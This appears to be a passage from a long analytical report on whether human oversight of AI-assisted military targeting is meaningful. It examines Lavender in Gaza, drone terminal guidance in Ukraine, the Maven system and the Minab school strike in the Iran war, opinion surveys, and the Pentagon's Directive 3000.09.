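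The records of what went wrong have gaps too. Aegis did not preserve data on what the captain and his air adviser did at their displays, and Iran did not supply the airliner's flight recorder. The crew's memories were a poor substitute. Several remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet around the time the ship fired, but it was then above 12,000 feet and descended to 7,800 only after the missiles hit it. Crowe's first public account had it diving outside its air corridor at about that height. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Fogarty's report contradicted him on each point. Without the tapes, the false version might have survived. In both countries, the armed forces were also investigating themselves or a close ally.

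The Vincennes file contains one useful comparison, with the USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and tracked the same airliner. The captain of the Sides decided that the airliner was no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian pilgrimage flight and reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The comparison is limited, though, because the airliner was not heading for the Sides and nobody was shooting at the ship.

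## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's memories against the Aegis tapes, but outsiders have no comparable records from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They depend on anonymous officers, official briefings, company executives and retired officials who know how targeting normally works. Some of these sources took part in the decisions they describe, while others infer what probably happened.

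### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program of that name. The article reported that the program scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using signs such as frequent changes of phone and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At its peak, the program had flagged as many as 37,000 people.

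According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had correctly identified a person's links to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone. One officer, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

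At that rate, a single officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and a check that the target was male would catch only the women among them. The number of unlawful targets could be higher, because the law does not allow an army to attack everyone with links to Hamas. The officers said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defence workers or people who had the same name as a militant. These figures are for people the program flagged, not people the army killed.

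The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but they conflict less about the human check, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it.

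The officers gave first-hand accounts of their own conduct, which did them little credit. But there were only six of them, all anonymous, and they may not have been typical. The Guardian's coverage adds little confirmation because it relied on the same six people, whose accounts +972 had shared with it (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024 the New York Times reported, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order of 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. That is better support for the similar limit of 15 or 20 that Abraham's sources had given for junior militants, but it does not confirm the 20-second check.

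Lavender was also only one step in the process. The Conversation describes two other programs from +972's reporting: Habsora, which proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family. An officer who approved a name could not have known who would be in the house when the alert came. However carefully the officer checked the name, somebody still had to judge proportionality later, for that house at that hour.

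### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, machines often take over at the end of an attack. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its camera feed, but the radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind hills or buildings. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The drone's computer stores the target's appearance, finds the target in each new camera frame and steers towards it until impact.

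Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link 500 metres from a truck that the pilot has marked. For the next 20 seconds, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian car stops beside the truck or the software starts following a similar vehicle. Marking the truck from 2 kilometres away would protect the drone better against jamming, but nobody might be able to call off the attack for 80 seconds. The pilot has still seen the truck on live video and chosen it, while Abraham's sources did not have to do as much before approving a name.

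The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is thinner. The most detailed public case from 2026 is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, which killed three civilians. Elke Schwarz, one of Heller's critics, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey describe it in Asia Times, relying on the New York Times. The drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station. As it approached, an AI system picked the exact point to hit, probably propane tanks it had been trained to recognise.

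Schwarz and Dorsey treat the attack as a sign that weapons are sliding towards full autonomy. But people had chosen the petrol station, and the software determined only where and when to hit it. Under the American directive, the drone might count as semi-autonomous, since an operator had selected a specific target. Its software could still have made the attack deadlier, because exploding propane can kill people who would have survived a hit on the roof. Whether the attack was lawful depends first on the operators' reasons for choosing a petrol station, not on the software.

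A drone that flew along a road and attacked any truck it recognised would be a clearer case of a machine choosing its own targets. Some drones may already do this, but neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed a case when they issued their August warning. Outsiders would struggle to confirm a case, because the wreckage of a drone that searched for a truck may look the same as the wreckage of a drone whose pilot marked the truck.

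Companies in Ukraine have experience with this technology, but they also sell it. Military Times interviewed Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who builds and deploys what the outlet calls semi-autonomous drones. The interview helps show how manufacturers describe their products, but not what soldiers do when the link to a drone fails.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that the company Palantir builds for it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations, interviews and Palantir's documents to explain how the software works. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets.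 When a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program.

Maven mainly saves staff time on gathering information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data, which left 3 percent, or about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift, to analyse it. In 2024 Central Command, the headquarters that ran the Iran campaign, already fed 179 data sources into Maven. As in the example of the six analysts, faster retrieval can leave more time for judgment or allow more strikes.

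Anthropic's language model Claude was used in Maven, but early coverage gave it a larger role than the evidence supports. Defense One (2026) disputed a report that a "Claude-based system" was involved in many core decisions, and described the chatbot as one component of the larger system. Albergotti (2026) writes in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents.

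It is less clear how many of the targets Maven proposed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. But software can "support" a strike by finding the target or merely by displaying it on a map. Albergotti's sources said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas people had built the lists of fixed sites over decades.

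### What one target every 86 seconds proves

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. Several teams can review different targets at the same time, and they can start before the first strike, so this rate alone does not prove that nobody could have examined the targets properly. The table shows the average time per target if each target goes to one team and the teams work around the clock.

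| Teams working in parallel | Review on the day of the strikes | Review spread over the 48 hours before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |

A single team's review would almost certainly have been nominal, while 20 teams could have done a thorough one, at least for fixed sites. The Pentagon has not published the number of teams, so the tempo alone is not enough to establish how thorough the review was. The average would also obscure cases where a commander spent an hour on one difficult target and approved the next fifty as a batch.

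There is some reason to suspect the number was small. According to CSIS, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people had reviewed the first day's targets in Iran one by one, in two 12-hour shifts of ten, they would have had about 14 minutes per target, provided they did no other work. But the exercises measured how much the cell produced, and CSIS gives no figure for how many wrong targets it caught. Central Command also had a far larger staff to draw on.

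A fast campaign does not require software like Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the first days in Iran nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If so, the 2003 assault was more than half as large, and it was carried out without Maven. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's claim that 1,000 targets a day was ten times what had been possible before, unless CSIS meant the output of a given number of staff.

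Palantir's own figures need similar care. Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* reports that Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, spoke of 2,000 strikes in 48 hours and credited the technology and the troops. On 5 March, the sixth day of the war, Central Command still counted only "more than 2,000 targets". Both could be true if some targets were hit more than once, but Palantir has a commercial interest in the more impressive figure.

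The pace later fell. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At that rate, 20 teams would have had 84 minutes for each target. Brennan also cites Cooper's remark that AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. Whether that is alarming depends on which processes he meant. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to American pilots from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, and getting a warning sooner does not impair anyone's judgment.

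Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, nevertheless thinks operators had too little time to check intelligence. He calls the window "exceedingly small" in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), and expects mistakes as a result. Feldstein is an informed observer, but he did not take part in the campaign and does not say how long the window was.

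Accuracy figures would be more informative than figures on speed. Military Times gives Maven's accuracy in identifying objects as 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, but these figures predate the war and newer models may do much better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

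### The school in Minab

At around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the strike.

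President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. Within a week, however, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, three sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen. Explanations so far for why the school was still on the target list differ on where in the process the failure occurred.

#### Outdated intelligence

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame human analysts. They say the compound was a "deliberate" target that staff had selected long in advance. By their account, analysts overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing old and new images,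 they had little reason to doubt it.

Much of this is inference from normal procedure, as the repeated "would have" in the article suggests. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, also thought that the missile had flown to the coordinates it was given, but he had no inside knowledge. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, was more critical of the reviewers. He told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the first image is only the start of a targeter's work. He called the strike a failure of basic doctrine.

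According to The Decoder, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted that the building was a school, but the note went unnoticed in unconnected databases. In that case, the army had the right information but failed to get it to the people who approved the strike.

#### Ignored warnings

The most serious allegation came in July, when Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, although it relies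 on the same CNN sources.

This changes the account that Albergotti gave in March. Reviewers who had seen such a warning did have a reason to doubt the target, and a commander who dismissed it had the information and the authority to wait. The base was a fixed target. Commanders may have wanted to hit it before its crews dispersed, but they chose that deadline themselves and were not responding to an approaching missile.

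#### Maven's recommendation

Other reports give the software a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the recommendation, because a person who approves a recommendation without checking it has also made the final decision. O'Connor cites other outlets' reports that officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

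Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, had earlier told the BBC that the military is responsible for how Maven is used, according to Dataconomy. The denial may be narrowly accurate, since software can process a false database entry exactly as designed. But if Maven ranked the site highly, it may have made an old mistake look like a new finding. In experiments, people have often deferred to such advice when they could not check it.

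These explanations are compatible. An analyst may have failed to update the entry, Maven may have recommended the site based on that entry, and a commander may have dismissed the warning about its age. If CNN's sources are right, that warning was the easiest chance to stop the strike, and blaming "AI" or "humans" as a whole hides this.

More automation might have helped. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. But the military already had automatic warnings and commanders went ahead anyway, so another warning would help only if it blocked the strike until someone had looked at new imagery and recorded the result.

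### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

In March the Pentagon announced an investigation by a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. After such a strike, military analysts almost always carry out a third stage of damage assessment, in which they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered one. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented and said the Pentagon was in "damage control".

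A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is possible, but Cohen's other sources said that the two reviews could have run at the same time. They also said that only a few officers had access to the interviews, so commanders who were still striking Iran could not learn from them.

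Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). That month, Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November. The delay doesn't show what the report contains, but it leaves the public dependent on sources who may be protecting their own part of the organisation. Intelligence staff have a reason to stress that commanders ignored warnings, while Palantir and the officers who championed Maven have a reason to stress bad data.

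### Nominal oversight and the missing records

Of the three wars, the one in Gaza has the strongest evidence that human oversight was only nominal. If Abraham's sources are telling the truth, officers approved strikes without the time or information to judge them. Their testimony does not show how many units worked this way, or for how long.

In Ukraine, a pilot using terminal guidance sees and chooses the target and loses control only for the last part of the flight, so the guidance does not by itself make the pilot's approval nominal. As far as anyone outside the Russian military knows, the attack in Zaporizhzhia is not an example of nominal oversight either.

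The pace of targeting in Iran suggests that some approvals were nominal, but does not prove it. The Minab strike may involve two different failures. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings could have assessed the strike and stopped it, so they had control and used it badly. A reviewer further down the chain, who saw an old image of a military base and no warning, would have had no realistic chance of noticing the school. Better information would have helped the reviewer, but the commanders needed a rule that they could not set aside for convenience.

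Most of these questions have answers in records that the armed forces probably hold:

| Open question | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did Israeli officers typically spend 20 seconds on a name? | Approval logs showing how long each file was open and which intelligence the officer viewed |
| Did the drone in Zaporizhzhia choose its target? | Its mission file and the list of objects its software could attack |
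| Was review in Iran more than a formality? | The number of review teams, the hours they worked and the targets they rejected |
| Who could have stopped the Minab strike? | The date of the imagery, the history of the analyst's note and the name of whoever dismissed the warning |

Logs of time and rejections would still not show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In Minab, the Pentagon skipped the assessment stage that would normally provide this check. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. This would expose the worst errors, but an army would also have to examine a random sample of ordinary strikes to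 learn how often its reviewers are wrong.

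## Surveys of the public and of military officers

Armed forces hold most of the records that would show how well officers check their targets, so it is easier to find out what people expect of those officers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, mostly before the Iran war and the strike on the school in Minab.

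### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The six uses differ in whether the AI contributes to lethal force and in how much it does without a person. Respondents rated each one from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so the midpoint is 4.

| Use of AI | Average of the nine countries | United States | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | 5.22 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
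| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.15 | UK, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | UK, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | UK, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | UK, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | UK, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

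In every country, respondents rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones, and the fully autonomous system lowest. But only the British average for that system fell below the midpoint of the scale. The gap between the average ratings for a system that suggests attacks and one that carries them out alone ranged from 0.2 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. Respondents disagreed more about the autonomous system than about any other use.

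Identifying targets for air strikes, which is close to what Maven does, scored almost as high as disrupting communications. But the question did not mention who would check the targets or for how long, so the high score does not show that respondents would accept a 20-second review. The wording of the autonomous item may also have raised its score, since it described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield and did not mention civilians.

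The differences between countries are approximate because people in different countries may use the scale differently. The averages also leave out respondents who felt unable to judge any of the six uses, about 7 percent in China and Taiwan but 28.5 percent in France. These respondents tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle, so the averages may somewhat overstate support.

### What predicts the answers

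The best predictor of support was what people thought of AI in general. Jungherr and his co-authors measured this with four statements about AI's benefits, such as boosting the economy and helping governments plan, none of which mentioned weapons. The model predicts that two otherwise similar respondents who differed by two points on these benefits would differ by 0.9 points in their average support for the six military uses. That is more than the gap between the most supportive country, China (5.39), and the least supportive, the UK (4.61). Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries.

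People who were more willing to accept military force also supported military AI more, though this mattered less. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive of military AI.

Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their country to have a dangerous technology because its adversaries will have it. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers for most statements, whatever the subject.

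Respondents also agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet German respondents gave the autonomous defence system an average rating of 4.15. Combined agreement with this principle and two similar statements hardly predicted support for military AI as a whole. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, it did predict opposition to the autonomous system, but much more weakly than views on AI's benefits predicted support.

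Some respondents may not have had enemy soldiers in mind when they agreed with the principle. Others may have assumed that a commander who switches the system on is in control of it. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" because "control" is ambiguous in this way.

### "Killer robots" and systems that protect soldiers

Researchers have known for a decade that opinion on autonomous weapons depends on how surveys describe the weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans in a survey of 1,000 opposed them. Michael Horowitz, who had defined meaningful control with Scharre, then tested how firm this opposition was. Some of his respondents read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Without such information, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*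 (2025), a review of opinion research, gives figures from what appears to be the same experiment. Support was 61 percent when the weapons were described as protecting soldiers and more effective, but 41 percent when they were described as offensive and no better than existing ones. Support also rose when respondents were told that other countries were developing the weapons.

Horowitz (2016) concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in breach of the Martens Clause. The clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Carpenter replied in a comment on Horowitz's post that conscience concerns what people think is moral, not what they think is expedient, and that the experiment had made respondents think only about military necessity.

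Carpenter is right that the information was one-sided. Horowitz acknowledged that no group read that the weapons were worse than others, and expected that such information would have increased opposition. But Horowitz's narrower conclusion holds. An opinion that shifts this much with a sentence of context is weak evidence of a settled moral judgment. A question without context is not neutral either, since people who know little about a subject may answer based on whatever the words bring to mind. For example, the same gun could be called a "killer robot", which suggests a machine that turns on people, or "a system that protects soldiers", which suggests defense.

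People's own explanations can help separate moral reasons from practical ones. According to Good Authority, supporters in Carpenter's survey mostly hoped to save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Later experiments gave respondents some of the information about risks that earlier surveys had left out. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, tested people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

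Commercial and advocacy polls also vary in their wording. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinates the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a poll that the campaign commissioned in 26 countries. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults. Two more American polls appeared in early 2026, in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and in *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a legal minimum of human involvement.

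| Published by | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Using lethal autonomous weapons | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
| Axios | Developing "AI-enabled weapons" | 48% opposed, 39% in favour |
| Axios | Developing them if another country is doing so | 53% in favour |
| ITIF | Whether a human should always make the final decision on lethal force | 79% agreed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Whether an operator must approve before an AI-powered system can kill | 73% said definitely or probably |

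These results are compatible, since someone can support AI-enabled weapons and still want a person to approve each shot. The 26-country poll of 2018 and the nine-country study asked different questions in different countries, so they do not show that the public has become more accepting since 2018. *Adopting AI* (2023), which compared American attitudes in 2018 and 2020, found a slight increase in opposition to military uses.

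### Officers' trust in military AI

Officers' attitudes have more practical importance because officers will have to use these systems or send others to use them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. The officers read about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy, then rated their trust in nine versions of the technology. The versions varied randomly in nine features, including purpose, precision, autonomy and the number of civilians killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects trust.

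The officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. These scores equal roughly 3.7 and 3.4 on the five-point scale the officers had used, so even the autonomous versions scored slightly above neutral. The officers also trusted manually operated versions less than those with shared control. If they had thought humans and machines compete for control and had wanted humans to win, they should have trusted the manual versions most.

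Civilian deaths reduced trust much more than autonomy did. Trust fell by 0.31 when deaths went from the lowest to the highest number, and by 0.09 when shared control was replaced with full autonomy. Trust rose with precision and was higher with international regulation than without it. Full autonomy was especially unwelcome in strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

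Unlike the public in the Gallup and Horowitz surveys, the officers were not swayed by whether China or Russia had the same technology. But the officers were asked about trust and the public about support, and an enemy's new weapon may make people want one like it without giving them any reason to expect their own to work. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had already warned that officers may authorise systems in which they have little confidence. A government therefore could not tell from officers' trust whether they will refuse a bad system.

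The sample was small: in an article for Brookings, Lushenko counted nearly 100 usable responses, which gave more than 800 ratings. He described the officers as a convenience sample that did not represent the US military. Most were more senior than the analysts who review targets one by one. The 2026 article applies the results to strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about a technology being used in a war. The results may therefore be more relevant to weapons than to advice to presidents.

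### Wanting a human to decide, and deferring to the machine

Most Americans want a person to make the final decision on lethal force, yet people in experiments often followed a machine's wrong advice when they could not check it. The surveys and the experiments measure different things. Survey respondents choose a rule for other people, calmly and in advance, while participants in the experiments have to decide about one image when they are unsure of their memory of it and a machine disagrees with them. Someone could therefore sincerely favour the rule and still give in to the machine.

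A person who defers to a machine still meets the public's demand for a human decision, as most polls word it, so the demand is compatible with nominal oversight. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who reversed their judgment because of a robot still made the final decision on whether to fire. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds also meets the demand that "a human operator" approve it.

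Adding the word "meaningful" does not seem to change the answers much. Rocco's *New Poll* reports that 75 percent of respondents agreed that decisions on lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", close to the 73 percent in the same poll who wanted an operator's approval. Respondents may have assumed that anyone who approves a strike has exercised judgment.

A survey question about medical scans suggests that people also expect a second opinion to help. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Only 3 percent chose AI alone, while 81 percent wanted both. They may have expected the pair to catch mistakes that either would miss alone, which is sensible if the doctor reads the scan independently rather than merely confirming the AI's reading. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people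 working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### Opinion as evidence

Surveys cannot establish whether human oversight works. Even if 79 percent of people want a human to decide, that human may still fail to spot a school in an old satellite image. Officers may trust a poor program or distrust a good one, so their stated trust cannot replace a count of the errors they catch.

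Surveys also cannot settle whether human control is morally or legally required. If killing without a human decision violates the victim's dignity, it does so even where most people approve of it. The Martens Clause may give public opinion a legal role, but lawyers disagree about what "public conscience" means and whether a poll can measure it. Even if polls can measure it, answers that change when a rival buys the same weapon would be an unstable basis for a prohibition.

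Surveys can show which policies the public is likely to accept. The nine-country study suggests that a government would meet more resistance to weapons that kill without human intervention than to software that finds targets. Nominal oversight could therefore receive little public scrutiny, because target-finding software sounds acceptable when an officer approves the targets.

Surveys also rarely reach the people most likely to be attacked with these weapons. The nine countries did not include Ukraine, and none of the polls described here was designed to represent people in Gaza or Iran. A 2015 online survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, did ask respondents to imagine being a target. In that survey, 71 percent wanted their own country to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, and 60 percent would rather be attacked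 by remotely operated ones.

A more useful survey would describe how an officer reviews each target. Respondents could choose between an officer who sees a label for 20 seconds and one who watches the video for ten minutes, then say how many fewer targets they would accept their army striking to get the longer review. Their answers would show whether they want a person to examine the evidence or only to approve the strike.

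## Government rules and company contracts

Most Americans in the polls wanted a person to approve each lethal strike. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, does not require this, but even officers have thought it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the office that coordinates defences against small drones, said that a human had to authorise the engagement at some point. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

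### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the design of weapons. According to a US government white paper from August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Deciding when and where to send a weapon may be enough to meet the standard.

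Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. For example, a drone with a 30-minute limit could not keep hunting for a launcher after 30 minutes without further input. Article 36 considers similar limits on time and area essential to control, but the directive sets no maximum, so a commander could set a limit of 30 hours.

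Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the tests do not have to show that the weapon never attacks the wrong target. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

The operator's display must be easy for a trained person to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules don't require designers to show why the software chose a target. Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but these people could be engineers rather than operators. The operator who approved the strike on the van saw a label and a score but no video, and that display might have met the rules.

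Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed it and, before fielding, that operators have adequate training. A weapon needs a new review if new algorithms, missions or targets take it well outside what the officials approved.

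Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

| Exempt weapon | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously |
| Defences of bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles | An operator supervises, the targets are objects and not people, and the attack is urgent or threatens to overwhelm the defenders |
| Defences of deployed uncrewed vehicles | An operator supervises, and the targets are objects |
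| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | The targets are objects |

An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for "urgent military need". The directive's testing rules and the legal review of the weapon still apply after a waiver. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

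Under the first exemption, a drone that could work autonomously, such as the Altius, can skip the senior review if the army intends to use it only against targets that an operator has selected. A commander who later wanted to let it choose its own targets would need approval first, but the directive does not require a technical lock to prevent the switch.

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a statement Breaking Defense quoted when the new version came out. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The process also protects people only if officials follow it. An October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the department's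 own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's responsible AI strategy, but the finding does not establish that any weapon skipped its senior review.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about adopting AI faster and includes little detail on what the update should contain. The new version should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the department must review it every year. The memorandum mentions human oversight only in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", defined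 as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not specify who must be able to do this or how quickly.

Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the department would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to put reliability first.

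The deadline for the revision was 3 September. As of 2 December 2026, there was no public report that the Pentagon had published it, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. The department could have issued a new version quietly, but it must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days.

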